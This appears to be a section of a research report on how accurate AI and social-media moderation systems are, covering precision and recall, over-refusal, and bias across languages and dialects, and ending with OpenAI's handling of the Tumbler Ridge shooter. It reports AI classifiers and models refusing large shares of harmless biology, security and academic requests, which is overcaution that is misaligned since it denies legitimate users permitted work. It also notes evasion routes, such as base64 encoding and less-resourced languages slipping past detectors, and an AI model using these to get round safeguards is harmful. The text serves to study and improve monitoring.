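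The correlation offers little reassurance because it compares averages for whole groups, which can agree even when many individual decisions are wrong. The classifiers were also judged against another Anthropic model, so the comparison would not reveal a blind spot they shared with it. And because Clio looks for groups, it will not find a single grave case. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged this last limit and said that Anthropic took no automatic action against users based on Clio's groups alone. The classifiers they examined are long out of date, but the method still works on newer ones without requiring staff to read thousands of private chats.

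### Error rates reported by platforms

Social media companies have been estimating their mistakes for longer than AI companies have, and on a much larger scale. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company had been removing millions of items a day, and that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes. That implies a precision of 80 to 90%.

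Meta then used its automated systems more selectively. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) states that they had fallen by more than 75%. Meta's first global figures, for the third quarter, show that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, according to a Meta statement quoted by Social Media Today. These figures come from samples that people label. Meta acknowledges that the labellers also make mistakes, and it may have two people check an item and a third settle disagreements.

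The same results can look very different depending on the denominator. Meta emphasised that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. But people had posted hundreds of billions of items, and Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in three months, as Hannah Nightingale reported in *The Post Millennial*. Meta's next figures, in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), showed that the mistake rate mostly held steady in the last quarter of 2025, except that the number of false positives rose by more than 100% in at least part of the data.

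Social Media Today pointed out that removing less content is an easy way to make fewer mistakes. It also noted a 20% drop in how much bullying and harassment Meta's systems found before users reported it. Facebook had more violent content, bullying and harassment after Meta's policy changes, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta replied that the prevalence of violating content stayed largely the same for most types of abuse. Both may be right, since there could have been small increases in only a few categories. Any new threshold would still have traded mistaken removals against missed violations.

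The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures from the first reports in a common format, which cover the second half of 2025. The table shows some of these figures. Accuracy here means the share of all decisions, whether to act on content or leave it alone, that were right.

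| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Facebook reported 100% accuracy while missing nearly half of the violations, which is possible because the vast majority of posts are harmless. If 1,000 of a million posts broke the rules, a system with Facebook's precision and recall would find 520 of them, miss 480 and wrongly remove about 22 others. That is about 502 mistakes in a million decisions, so its accuracy would be 99.95%, which rounds to 100%.

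A platform can also achieve high precision while missing almost all violations, by acting only on the most blatant cases. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy and 27.8 million removals in the first half of 2025. If that percentage describes the removals, it measures precision and leaves out the violations TikTok failed to remove. YouTube's recall of 0.15% is so low that it probably reflects an odd way of counting violations, but it shows how much precision and recall can differ.

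The figures also need caution because the platforms measured themselves. Trujillo and colleagues found that the platforms' reports often did not match the records of individual decisions they had sent to a European database. Facebook and Instagram, for example, reported extensive automated moderation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated.

Recall would be even harder for AI providers to measure than for platforms. A company can estimate precision by checking a few hundred of its flags, but to estimate recall it has to look for misuse among the exchanges it did not flag. If misuse occurs ten times in a million exchanges, a random sample of 100,000 will contain about one case. Reading that many public posts is expensive, and reading that many private conversations would also intrude on people whom nobody suspects. Under zero data retention, the text no longer exists.

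### Outside tests of misuse detectors

Invented prompts avoid the privacy problem, because the tester already knows which ones are harmful. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, used this approach in early 2025 to test detectors that companies can buy or download to protect their chatbots. Its benchmark, BELLS, contains 990 plain prompts on 11 subjects, from fraud to weapons, split equally among harmless, borderline and harmful. It also contains more than 5,000 versions of these prompts rewritten as jailbreaks, which use tricks of wording to try to get past a safeguard. Half of a detector's score depends on how rarely it flags plain harmless prompts, a quarter on how many plain harmful prompts it detects, and a quarter on how many harmful jailbreaks it detects.

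*The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, from CeSIA, reports that the specialised products did worse than general language models simply told to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the plain prompts in some very dangerous categories. Several products detected the form of a jailbreak but not the content of the prompt, so they would pass a direct question about making a bomb but flag a recipe for hot chocolate inside a jailbreak template. LLM Guard handled some elaborate tricks but missed every prompt written in base64, a standard text encoding that any programmer can produce in seconds.

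Models sometimes answered questions that they would themselves classify as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses were inconsistent with its own harm classifications on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large's on more than 50%. This is a reason to run a separate monitor even around a model that can classify harm accurately.

BELLS covered only a few products, and all of them are now old. CeSIA could not test the monitors that Anthropic and other large providers run, because outsiders have no access to them. A third of the plain prompts were harmful, which is thousands of times the likely rate in real traffic. A detector that does well on BELLS could therefore still have very low precision on real traffic.

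Newer systems still draw the complaint that they react to surface features. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it carry out laboratory data work. The models refused a significant share of routine tasks and failed to recognise many concealed threats. A flagged keyword could be enough for a refusal, while a hazard hidden in a protein structure file went undetected. *RefusalBench* (Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic, 2026) gave 19 leading models the same 141 biology prompts, ranging from benign to dual-use (useful for both good and harm). The strictest model refused 94.6% of the time and the most lenient 0.1%. Both studies mostly measure refusals, which do not in themselves close an account. But if companies disagree this much about what counts as dangerous biology, a scientist's chance of being flagged probably depends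 heavily on which assistant the laboratory uses.

### Blocked security and biology professionals

In 2026, the users who are hardest to classify correctly began to complain in large numbers. In April, security professional Graham Helton asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for interesting patterns in some new settings of git, a tool programmers use to track changes. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) reproduces the error message he received, which said that the request appeared to violate the usage policy and directed him to a verification form. Other users reported a surge of false positives from the classifier on Claude Opus 4.7, according to SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*.

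Claude Fable 5, released in June, was much stricter. In *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a writer for Understanding AI found that asking "What is protein?" was enough to get a user moved to a weaker model. A pseudonymous tester, seconds0, put 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions to it, and the classifier blocked 43. It blocked every question on high-school biology but only 73% of those on virology, even though virology is presumably closer to what Anthropic was worried about. It blocked none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The sample was small and the classifier soon changed, but the pattern fits the point about clustering, since the overall false-positive rate was 36% while the rates for individual subjects ranged from 0% to 100%. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models, also saw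 refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

Anthropic replied that much of this was deliberate. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". The margin makes the classifiers more likely to catch the harmful requests beyond it, and a jailbreak that only slightly fools them may get only a harmless answer. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It argued that the alternative was to delay the release for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology or hacking.

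Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model for more than two weeks. Anthropic said that much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but admitted that the classifier would also flag more harmless coding and debugging. Meta had loosened its enforcement after criticism for removing too much, whereas Anthropic tightened its own further after a single miss alarmed the government. In both cases, the company adjusted its threshold to reduce the type of error that was causing it more trouble at the time.

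Anthropic eased some of the biology restrictions in August. It rewrote the rules used to train the classifier, spelled out more harmless uses, and consulted experts. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology requests that went to a weaker model by about 85%, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Patients could now ask about lab results and students about cells. Professional researchers gained much less, because the classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

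Whether these researchers count as false positives depends on the definition. In its September system card, Anthropic counts as false positives only uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block penetration testing, in which a specialist breaks into a system with its owner's permission, until Anthropic has better ways to give access only to people it trusts. Blocking a penetration tester who is working lawfully is therefore correct by Anthropic's definition, though it would be a false positive under any definition based on whether the use was harmful. Under Anthropic's definition, a provider can report a falling false-positive rate while still turning away the same professionals.

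People can't complain about a safeguard unless they know it has acted on them. Fable 5 at first had a hidden safeguard against using it to develop advanced language models. After researchers criticized this, Anthropic made the safeguard visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "we made the wrong tradeoff". The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

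Providers' longer-term answer is to check the person as well as the text. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues for this because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question about a virus. It proposes that software detect such questions and then consider verified facts about who is asking.

Anthropic now does something like this through its Cyber Verification Program, which loosens safeguards for approved users in three tiers. The first covers defensive work such as analysing malware, and individuals can apply for it, including independent researchers and bug bounty hunters. The second covers authorised penetration testing, and the third is for specialised access, according to Anthropic. A similar programme serves life scientists.

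Verification should help considerably with the clustering problem, because it sets different thresholds for the people who receive most of the false flags. But it also shifts some of the error from judging texts to judging people. An attacker might steal a verified account, and an honest researcher may lack the right paperwork. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a doctoral student in immunology with five years' experience complained that the safeguards limited half of the work and that there was no way around them. The student had a personal account, although the department paid for the subscription.

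## Unequal errors across languages and groups

Some people attract false flags because of the language or dialect they write in, as security researchers and biologists do because of their work. Over-enforcement means acting against too much harmless use in a given language or group, and under-enforcement means acting against too little harmful use. A group can suffer both at once if a platform removes its members' jokes and leaves up the threats they receive.

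Most of the research concerns hate speech and harassment on social media. AI providers look for these too, along with weapons, hacking and fraud, but much less is public about which users their errors affect most.

### Causes of unequal errors

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, and far more of these examples exist in some languages than in others. About 64% of websites are in English, though only 16% of the world's people speak it, according to *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), a comparison of how platforms moderate four languages. Researchers call a language "low-resource" if it lacks good and varied training text. Tamil is low-resource despite having about 80 million speakers.

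Dialects make the shortage worse. About 100 million people speak the Arabic dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, where the same word can mean different things in different places. Automated systems often do badly on text in these dialects because the training data does not represent it, according to a report on Maghrebi Arabic by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a US digital rights group. People also mix two languages in one sentence, and Quechua speakers may spell a word several ways because they mostly use the language in speech.

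Even plentiful data can be labelled wrongly. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not unique to them. They asked paid online workers whether each tweet could offend anyone. Workers who saw only the text answered yes for 42.5% of the tweets in the dialect. Other workers were also told which dialect the tweet was probably in and prompted to treat this as a clue to the author's race. They answered yes for 33.1%. Some of them may have answered no only to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. But labellers usually get no context, and a classifier trained on their answers will learn their misreadings.

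Reclaimed slurs are especially hard to classify. Members of a group may use an old insult as a friendly greeting, while the same word from an outsider is abuse. The text can be identical, so no reader could label it correctly without knowing who is speaking. Classifiers can also misjudge milder expressions. Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, although speakers of the dialect that uses the first phrasing understand both as harmless.

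Some errors come from the rules themselves. Tamil users told Elswah and colleagues that platforms did not act on caste-based harassment because their American policies did not mention caste. Former Quechua moderators described applying a policy translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. They left some harmful posts up because the words had no Spanish equivalent and so broke no written rule.

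### One threshold for everyone

A provider can also create unequal errors by applying one threshold to groups whose scores are distributed differently. Suppose a classifier gives each message a score from 0 to 1. The table shows invented counts of the messages it would flag out of 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful ones from each group.

| Group | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
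| Standard English | 100 harmless, 95 harmful | 20 harmless, 80 harmful | 5 harmless, 40 harmful |
| A dialect that labellers often misread | 300 harmless, 98 harmful | 100 harmless, 90 harmful | 20 harmless, 60 harmful |
| A language with little training data | 20 harmless, 40 harmful | 5 harmless, 20 harmful | 1 harmless, 5 harmful |

If the provider uses a threshold of 0.7 for everyone, it flags 10% of harmless messages in the dialect and 2% in standard English. In the language with little training data, nearly all messages score low, so the provider rarely flags harmless ones but misses 80% of harmful ones. With a threshold of 0.9, the provider would flag fewer harmless messages in the dialect, but it would miss most of the misuse in standard English and nearly all of it in the language with little training data.

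The provider could instead set a separate threshold for each group. Thresholds of 0.7 for standard English, 0.9 for the dialect and 0.5 for the third language would give all three a false-positive rate of 2%. Recall would still differ, at 80%, 60% and 40% respectively, because the classifier is worse at telling harmful from harmless text in the second and third groups. Separate thresholds can equalise one kind of error, but reducing both kinds would require a better classifier.

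Separate thresholds are also easier to apply to languages than to dialects. Software can usually detect that a message is in Tamil, but a provider that set a separate threshold for African American English would have to guess users' backgrounds from the way they write. Many users would resent that, even if it was meant to protect them.

Small differences in the rate of false flags can become large differences in the rate of wrongful bans. In the earlier example of a three-flag rule with independent errors, a false-positive rate of 0.05% led to bans for about 1.4% of innocent users. In a group with a false-positive rate of 0.25%, the same rule would ban about 46% of innocent users, so a fivefold difference in false flags would produce a more than thirtyfold difference in wrongful bans.

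### Evidence from posts in English

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested whether the training data was the source of unequal errors. They trained a simple word-counting classifier on each of five sets of tweets that people had labelled for abuse. They then ran the classifiers on samples from 1.1 million tweets by people whose language was typical of Black Americans and 14.5 million by people whose language was typical of white Americans.

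Nearly every classifier flagged the Black-aligned tweets more often. One labelled 17.3% of them offensive, compared with 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets, a ratio of about 2.7. Another labelled them harassment 1.4 times as often. Nobody had checked whether these tweets were abusive, so the ratios could combine errors with real differences in how people tweet. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained the same potentially offensive word. The gap usually shrank but did not disappear.

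Sap and colleagues measured errors more directly, on tweets that already had labels. Their classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of the tweets labelled inoffensive in African American English, compared with 9.0% in white-aligned English. Its overall accuracy was still higher on African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), probably because labellers had marked most of those tweets as offensive and the classifier had learned to reproduce their labels. The true false-positive rate was probably above 46.3%, because flagging a tweet that labellers had wrongly marked as offensive counted as correct.

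These were research classifiers. *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) studied people's experiences on real platforms by asking 909 US social media users whether they had lost posts or accounts in the past year for reasons they disagreed with.

| Group | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
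| Cisgender (not transgender) | 26% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Politically moderate | 25% | 10% |

Black participants were also more likely than white participants to have lost an account (16% against 10%), but the difference in lost posts was not statistically significant.

A second survey asked people in the affected groups what content of theirs platforms had removed. Of 70 conservatives, 14 described removed posts that the researchers judged clearly false, compared with 2 of 66 transgender participants. But 14 of the transgender participants described posts that a platform had removed as adult content even though the posts seemed to follow its rules, such as educational links about surgery. Black participants more often described having posts about racism removed.

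A high removal rate can therefore reflect more rule-breaking, more mistakes or both. The study by Haimson and colleagues provides only limited evidence for any of these, because it relied on participants' memories and the researchers could rarely see the posts. The researchers, who describe themselves as politically liberal, also had to decide what was false or within the rules.

Platforms can do this work much better from their own records, but they do not always want to. According to a press report that Haimson and colleagues cite, researchers at Facebook found in 2019 that a proposed automated system for Instagram would be 50% more likely to disable Black users' accounts than white users' accounts. Managers stopped the research, and the company later introduced similar rules that nobody had tested for racial bias.

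### Arabic, Hebrew and smaller languages

Meta did allow one detailed outside review. In May 2021, a dispute over evictions in East Jerusalem led to protests, rocket attacks and Israeli airstrikes, and many Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were suppressing their posts. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) to investigate. BSR interviewed staff and affected users, studied individual cases and examined internal data. It published its findings in September 2022.

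BSR found both kinds of error in both languages, but Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user and left up more Hebrew content that broke its rules. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the violence. BSR suspected that the Arabic classifiers made more mistakes on the Palestinian dialect, and that some posts had gone to reviewers who did not understand it. On the worst days, the number of cases rose as much as tenfold, and Meta did not have enough reviewers in either language.

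BSR gave no error rates. The internal data was not good enough to publish, and nobody knew how much rule-breaking content either population had posted. Comparing removals alone could not have settled whether Meta was biased, since the Arabic classifier and American terrorism law would both have increased Arabic removals. The case for unequal enforcement rests on the individual mistakes BSR found and on the missing classifier. These are fairly strong evidence of how the inequality arose but weak evidence of its size.

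The mistakes also compounded. When Meta wrongly removed a post, the user often received a strike, and strikes could make later posts harder to find. Users who did not appeal kept their strikes. Something similar could happen at an AI provider that increases its scrutiny of people with earlier flags, as Anthropic may do. A dialect speaker with two false flags would then face more scrutiny than a user with none.

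Three years later, Meta (2025) counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented. Since November 2024, it has sent Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand their dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors but has given no before-and-after figures. Because of limited resources, it decided not to measure how much hateful content attacks particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims.

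The shortage of suitable reviewers extends well beyond Arabic and Hebrew. Elswah and colleagues spent 18 months studying moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. They interviewed moderators, company staff and users, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries. Among Tamil users, 57.8% said a platform had removed or restricted their posts, compared with 42.2% for Quechua, 41.4% for Maghrebi Arabic and 22.4% for Kiswahili. The survey has the same weakness as Haimson's, since some of these removals may have been justified and users may not have noticed others.

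The interviews help explain these unequal errors. A Tunisian moderator might have to review posts from the Gulf in an unfamiliar dialect. Contractors hired mostly Kenyans to moderate Kiswahili, although Tanzania has more speakers. Some moderators received Tamil posts in machine-translated English without learning what the original language was. Moderators reported handling 700 to 1,000 items a day, which leaves about 30 to 40 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. By contrast, platforms often ignored Quechua for years, and some users wrote in it for that reason. One major company only recently brought in moderators who spoke indigenous languages.

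Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must also publish their moderator counts and accuracy figures for each official EU language. This is an improvement, but it leaves out Hebrew and all four languages in the study, since none of them is an official EU language. Moderator counts are also hard to interpret without context. Ten reviewers for Maltese could be plenty or far too few, depending on how many Maltese posts need review, and the count does not show whether they understand every dialect or spend most of their day on English.

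### Refusals and flags at AI companies

An assistant can treat people unequally by refusing harmless requests from some groups more often than from others, and a monitor can do so by flagging those requests more often. Users see a refusal at once, but they may not learn of a flag until the provider suspends the account. The assistant and the monitor also don't always fail together. A model might answer a harmful question in Kiswahili that it would refuse in English, and the monitor might catch the exchange or miss it too. Most public evidence concerns refusals, because anyone with an account can test for them.

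*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, an auditing system that repeats such tests every two weeks. Dai and colleagues collected more than 3,000 Wikipedia passages on 421 social and political topics. They asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat each passage, and counted refusals. They also ran the passages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that the company offers to developers. They gave DeepSeek every passage in both English and Chinese.

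The systems refused or flagged between 1.2% and 3.9% of the passages overall. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would, and DeepSeek refused many passages on subjects that China censors. GPT-4.1's refusals of passages about Israel rose sharply in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing some passages about abortion pills in early September, both without an announcement from OpenAI.

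This audit compares subjects and does not measure how the systems treat different groups of users. But people in different groups ask about different subjects, so an error about abortion pills mostly affects people who might need them. The test is also artificial, since few users ask a chatbot to repeat encyclopedia text. It is mainly useful for showing that a model's behaviour on one subject can change within weeks, so the results of a spring audit may be wrong by autumn.

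The best public evidence on unequal flagging comes from *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025). It tested OpenAI's moderation endpoint and four other commercial services, one from Amazon, one from Microsoft and two from Google, with about five million queries. The texts came from four datasets of hateful and harmless writing, including comments about eight groups that often face discrimination.

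OpenAI's service made very different errors on different kinds of text. In a collection of short, openly hateful posts and harmless ones, it flagged 41.1% of the harmless posts and missed 8.9% of the hateful ones. In a collection focused on stereotypes and insinuation, it flagged 9% of the harmless texts and missed 53.4% of the hateful ones. All five services tended to miss hate that used no slurs, especially against LGBTQ people, and to flag reclaimed slurs and replies that criticised hate speech. They often treated the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate. In one extreme case, a Google service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half were harmless.

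Part of the problem was a badly placed threshold, which wasted useful information in the scores from OpenAI's service. When the researchers compared random pairs of one hateful and one harmless text from a partly machine-written collection, the service scored the hateful text higher about 87% of the time. With the threshold applied, it classified only about 70% of texts correctly.

These results are closely relevant to how AI providers monitor their users, because Hartmann and colleagues describe OpenAI's endpoint as the hate-speech filter for ChatGPT. But the results date from 2024, and the current system also uses reasoning models and looks at behaviour. The tests covered single texts, whereas a monitor can read a whole conversation. The extra context may help, since all five services did relatively well on the collection with the longest comments.

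The platform evidence also transfers better to some harms than to others. Findings on dialect and reclaimed slurs apply most directly to harassment, threats and sexual content, where the classifier has to judge tone. They probably matter less for a request to modify a virus, which uses technical words in any dialect. Poor understanding of a whole language is a wider danger, because the classifier can miss a scam or a weapons request as easily as an insult.

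### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

The research classifiers of 2019 were simple programs trained on at most about 100,000 labelled tweets, and some only counted words. Current language models are trained on far more text in many more languages, and they can use the rest of a conversation to work out whether a word is an insult or a joke. They are very likely much better at Tamil or African American English.

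Anthropic's Clio, a tool that groups conversations by topic, offers some evidence that a model can perform about equally well across languages. Tamkin and colleagues generated almost 20,000 artificial conversations in several languages, with topics they already knew, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category. They report similarly high accuracy across languages. But the test measured how well Clio identified topics, which is easier than judging whether a user means harm. A model may correctly identify that a Kiswahili conversation is about pesticides and still misjudge why the user is asking.

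Clio's privacy rules could also hide problems in languages with few users. To protect privacy, Clio discards any group of conversations that comes from too few accounts. If Anthropic used Clio to look for misuse or false flags particular to Quechua speakers, the conversations might come from too few accounts to be kept.

People who build moderation tools still saw the gap in early 2025. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) draws on interviews with 22 researchers and practitioners who work on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua, and reports that moderation systems repeatedly struggle in such languages. Elswah and colleagues wrote that language models perform poorly in low-resource languages, but they relied on research from 2023, and models have improved greatly since.

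A strong second-stage model may not help with conversations that the first stage never passes to it. Suppose the two-stage system from the earlier example catches 81% of misuse in English, but its first stage catches only 50% of misuse in Tamil. The whole system would then catch 45% in Tamil, even if its second stage worked equally well in both languages. Anthropic's and Google's probes might have less of this problem than a small separate classifier would, because they use the main model's internal representation of the text. They would still need suitable training examples and a threshold that works in Tamil.

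Several causes of unequal errors also remain even when models get better at reading text. A model cannot tell who is using a reclaimed slur if nothing in the conversation reveals it. If developers train a model on labels that contain mistakes, it will repeat those mistakes, and if a rule omits caste, the model will enforce the rule with that omission. The gap has probably narrowed in widely used languages, where newer models have the most training data. There is too little evidence to say how much of the gap remains in providers' monitors for smaller languages and dialects.

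### What providers would have to publish

Reporting flags per language would be a start, but the figures could mislead. If a provider flagged Arabic conversations twice as often as English ones, its Arabic classifier might be worse, or Arabic accounts might include more organised spammers. BSR faced this problem at Meta. Outsiders need error rates, which someone can calculate only by checking which flags were right.

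A useful report would give at least the following for each major language, and for dialects where the provider has reason to expect trouble:

- the precision of flags and bans, based on a random sample that fluent speakers have checked with the surrounding conversation;
- the false-positive rate and recall on matched sets of harmless and harmful requests, written by native speakers instead of translated from English;
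- the thresholds, or at least whether they differ by language;
- the number of reviewers, the number of cases they handle, and whether they read the original or a translation.

With matched requests, testers also wouldn't have to collect data on users' race or religion. They can write the same harmless question in two dialects, or change only the name of a group, and compare which versions are flagged. Hartmann and colleagues changed the group names.

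The test sets would have to be large. If the monitor's false-positive rate were 0.05% in one language and 0.25% in another, a test with 200 harmless requests in each would often produce no flags and make the monitor look fair. With 10,000 requests in each, the provider could expect about 5 flags in the first language and 25 in the second.

Providers can reasonably object to publishing all their error rates. If a table showed that a monitor catches 85% of weapons requests in English and 30% in some smaller language, attackers would know which language to use. This objection applies more to recall than to false positives, so a provider could publish the false-positive rates in full and show the detailed recall figures only to independent auditors.

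Outsiders would also need a way to check the company's numbers. Hartmann and colleagues could test OpenAI's moderation endpoint because the company lets developers use it, but they have no access to the systems that lead to bans. A provider could let approved researchers run their own prompts through the live monitor without risking their accounts. The researchers would have to repeat the tests after each major update, since a new classifier or threshold can change the error rate for one language without affecting the average.

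## Human review and reports to the police

A human reviewer can correct a classifier's mistake before somebody loses their account or gets a visit from the police. The reviewer also has to judge whether a person who writes about violence is going to commit it. AI providers have made this judgement in public view only since early 2026, when it emerged that OpenAI had banned a future mass shooter without telling the police.

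### What a reviewer can see and decide

OpenAI's reviewers, who see a flagged passage in its context, have to judge both whether the user broke the usage policy and whether the user may carry out an act of violence. The first is often clear from the text, but the second usually depends on facts that aren't in it, such as whether the user owns a gun or has threatened the same person before.

Most bans for violence involve only the company and the user, according to OpenAI's April 2026 description. If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and rate the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. The company refers a case to the police only if it poses an imminent and credible risk to others. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing how private conversations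 with ChatGPT are.

OpenAI also has options between a ban and a referral. It may alert the parents of a teenager who shows signs of acute distress, if the family has linked its accounts. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that, since July 2026, the company has also told these parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. In October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat with someone who seems fixated on violence, and that the company might pause the account if this happened several times.

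Specialists in threat assessment, who judge whether a troubled person is moving towards violence, have much more information than a reviewer. They collect what relatives, teachers, colleagues and the police each know, because usually no single person knows everything relevant. Mother Jones (2026) interviewed five of these specialists in the United States and Canada, and pointed out that an AI company probably knows nothing about a user beyond what happens on its own service. The company may not know even that about users on business plans. One of the five specialists described about half a dozen recent threat cases involving chatbots, most of them about possible violence in corporate workplaces.

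Human review also takes time. The man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 asked ChatGPT how to make his gun ready about three minutes before he opened fire, according to chat logs obtained by the television station WCTV. No reviewer could have read that message and reached the police in time, so only a refusal or an automatic block could have helped. In Finland, by contrast, a boy who stabbed three girls at his school had used ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare, so a reviewer would have had time to act if the system had flagged him.

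### How staff time sets the threshold

ChatGPT was processing more than 2.5 billion queries a day by the spring of 2026, according to OpenAI figures that Mother Jones cites. If a classifier flagged 0.05% of them, there would be 1.25 million queries to review each day. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each case and six hours a day reviewing would get through 36, so OpenAI would need about 35,000 reviewers.

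If the company has 100 reviewers, they can read 3,600 cases a day. The company has to raise the threshold until the classifier flags only about 1.4 queries per million, or let software dismiss most of the flags. Either way, the size of the team determines which cases a person reads, and nobody has to decide how dangerous the cases just below the cutoff are.

The company could shorten each review instead. The platform moderators whom Elswah and colleagues interviewed spent about 35 seconds on each item. At that pace, 100 reviewers could get through about 62,000 flags a day, but nobody can read several evenings of conversation that fast. Combining all the flags on one account into a single case would save time without rushing reviewers. Reasoning models can also sort the cases first, but reviewers will then never see the ones the models wrongly dismiss.

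Demand for review is also uneven. A mass shooting in the news could bring an AI provider a surge of flags like the one that overwhelmed Meta's reviewers in May 2021. If the provider's team stays the same size, it must let cases wait or raise the threshold, and both are riskier at such a time. OpenAI's description doesn't include the number of reviewers or the time they spend on a case, so outsiders can't tell how much its threshold depends on danger and how much on staffing.

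### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. OpenAI's automated system flagged her account and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

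The user then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who come back, but it did not recognise her.

On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home in the town of Tumbler Ridge. She then went to a local secondary school, where she killed five students and a teacher before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI discovered the second account after her name became public, and gave it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force.

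O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canadian ministers. She wrote that, based on what the company could see in June, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its test for a referral. OpenAI had since relaxed the test with the help of mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts, so a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI would refer an account. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred this account under the new criteria. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in the automated systems.

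Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

The plaintiffs and OpenAI now dispute in court who made the decision. Seven families sued in April, and *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes thirty more complaints, filed in September by people who had been at the school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the department responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that the head of that department had been involved in the original decision, and denied that public relations had played any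 part.

### Detection, judgement and the second account

The detection part of monitoring worked in June 2025. The software flagged a future killer among hundreds of millions of users, and the case reached people who took it seriously.

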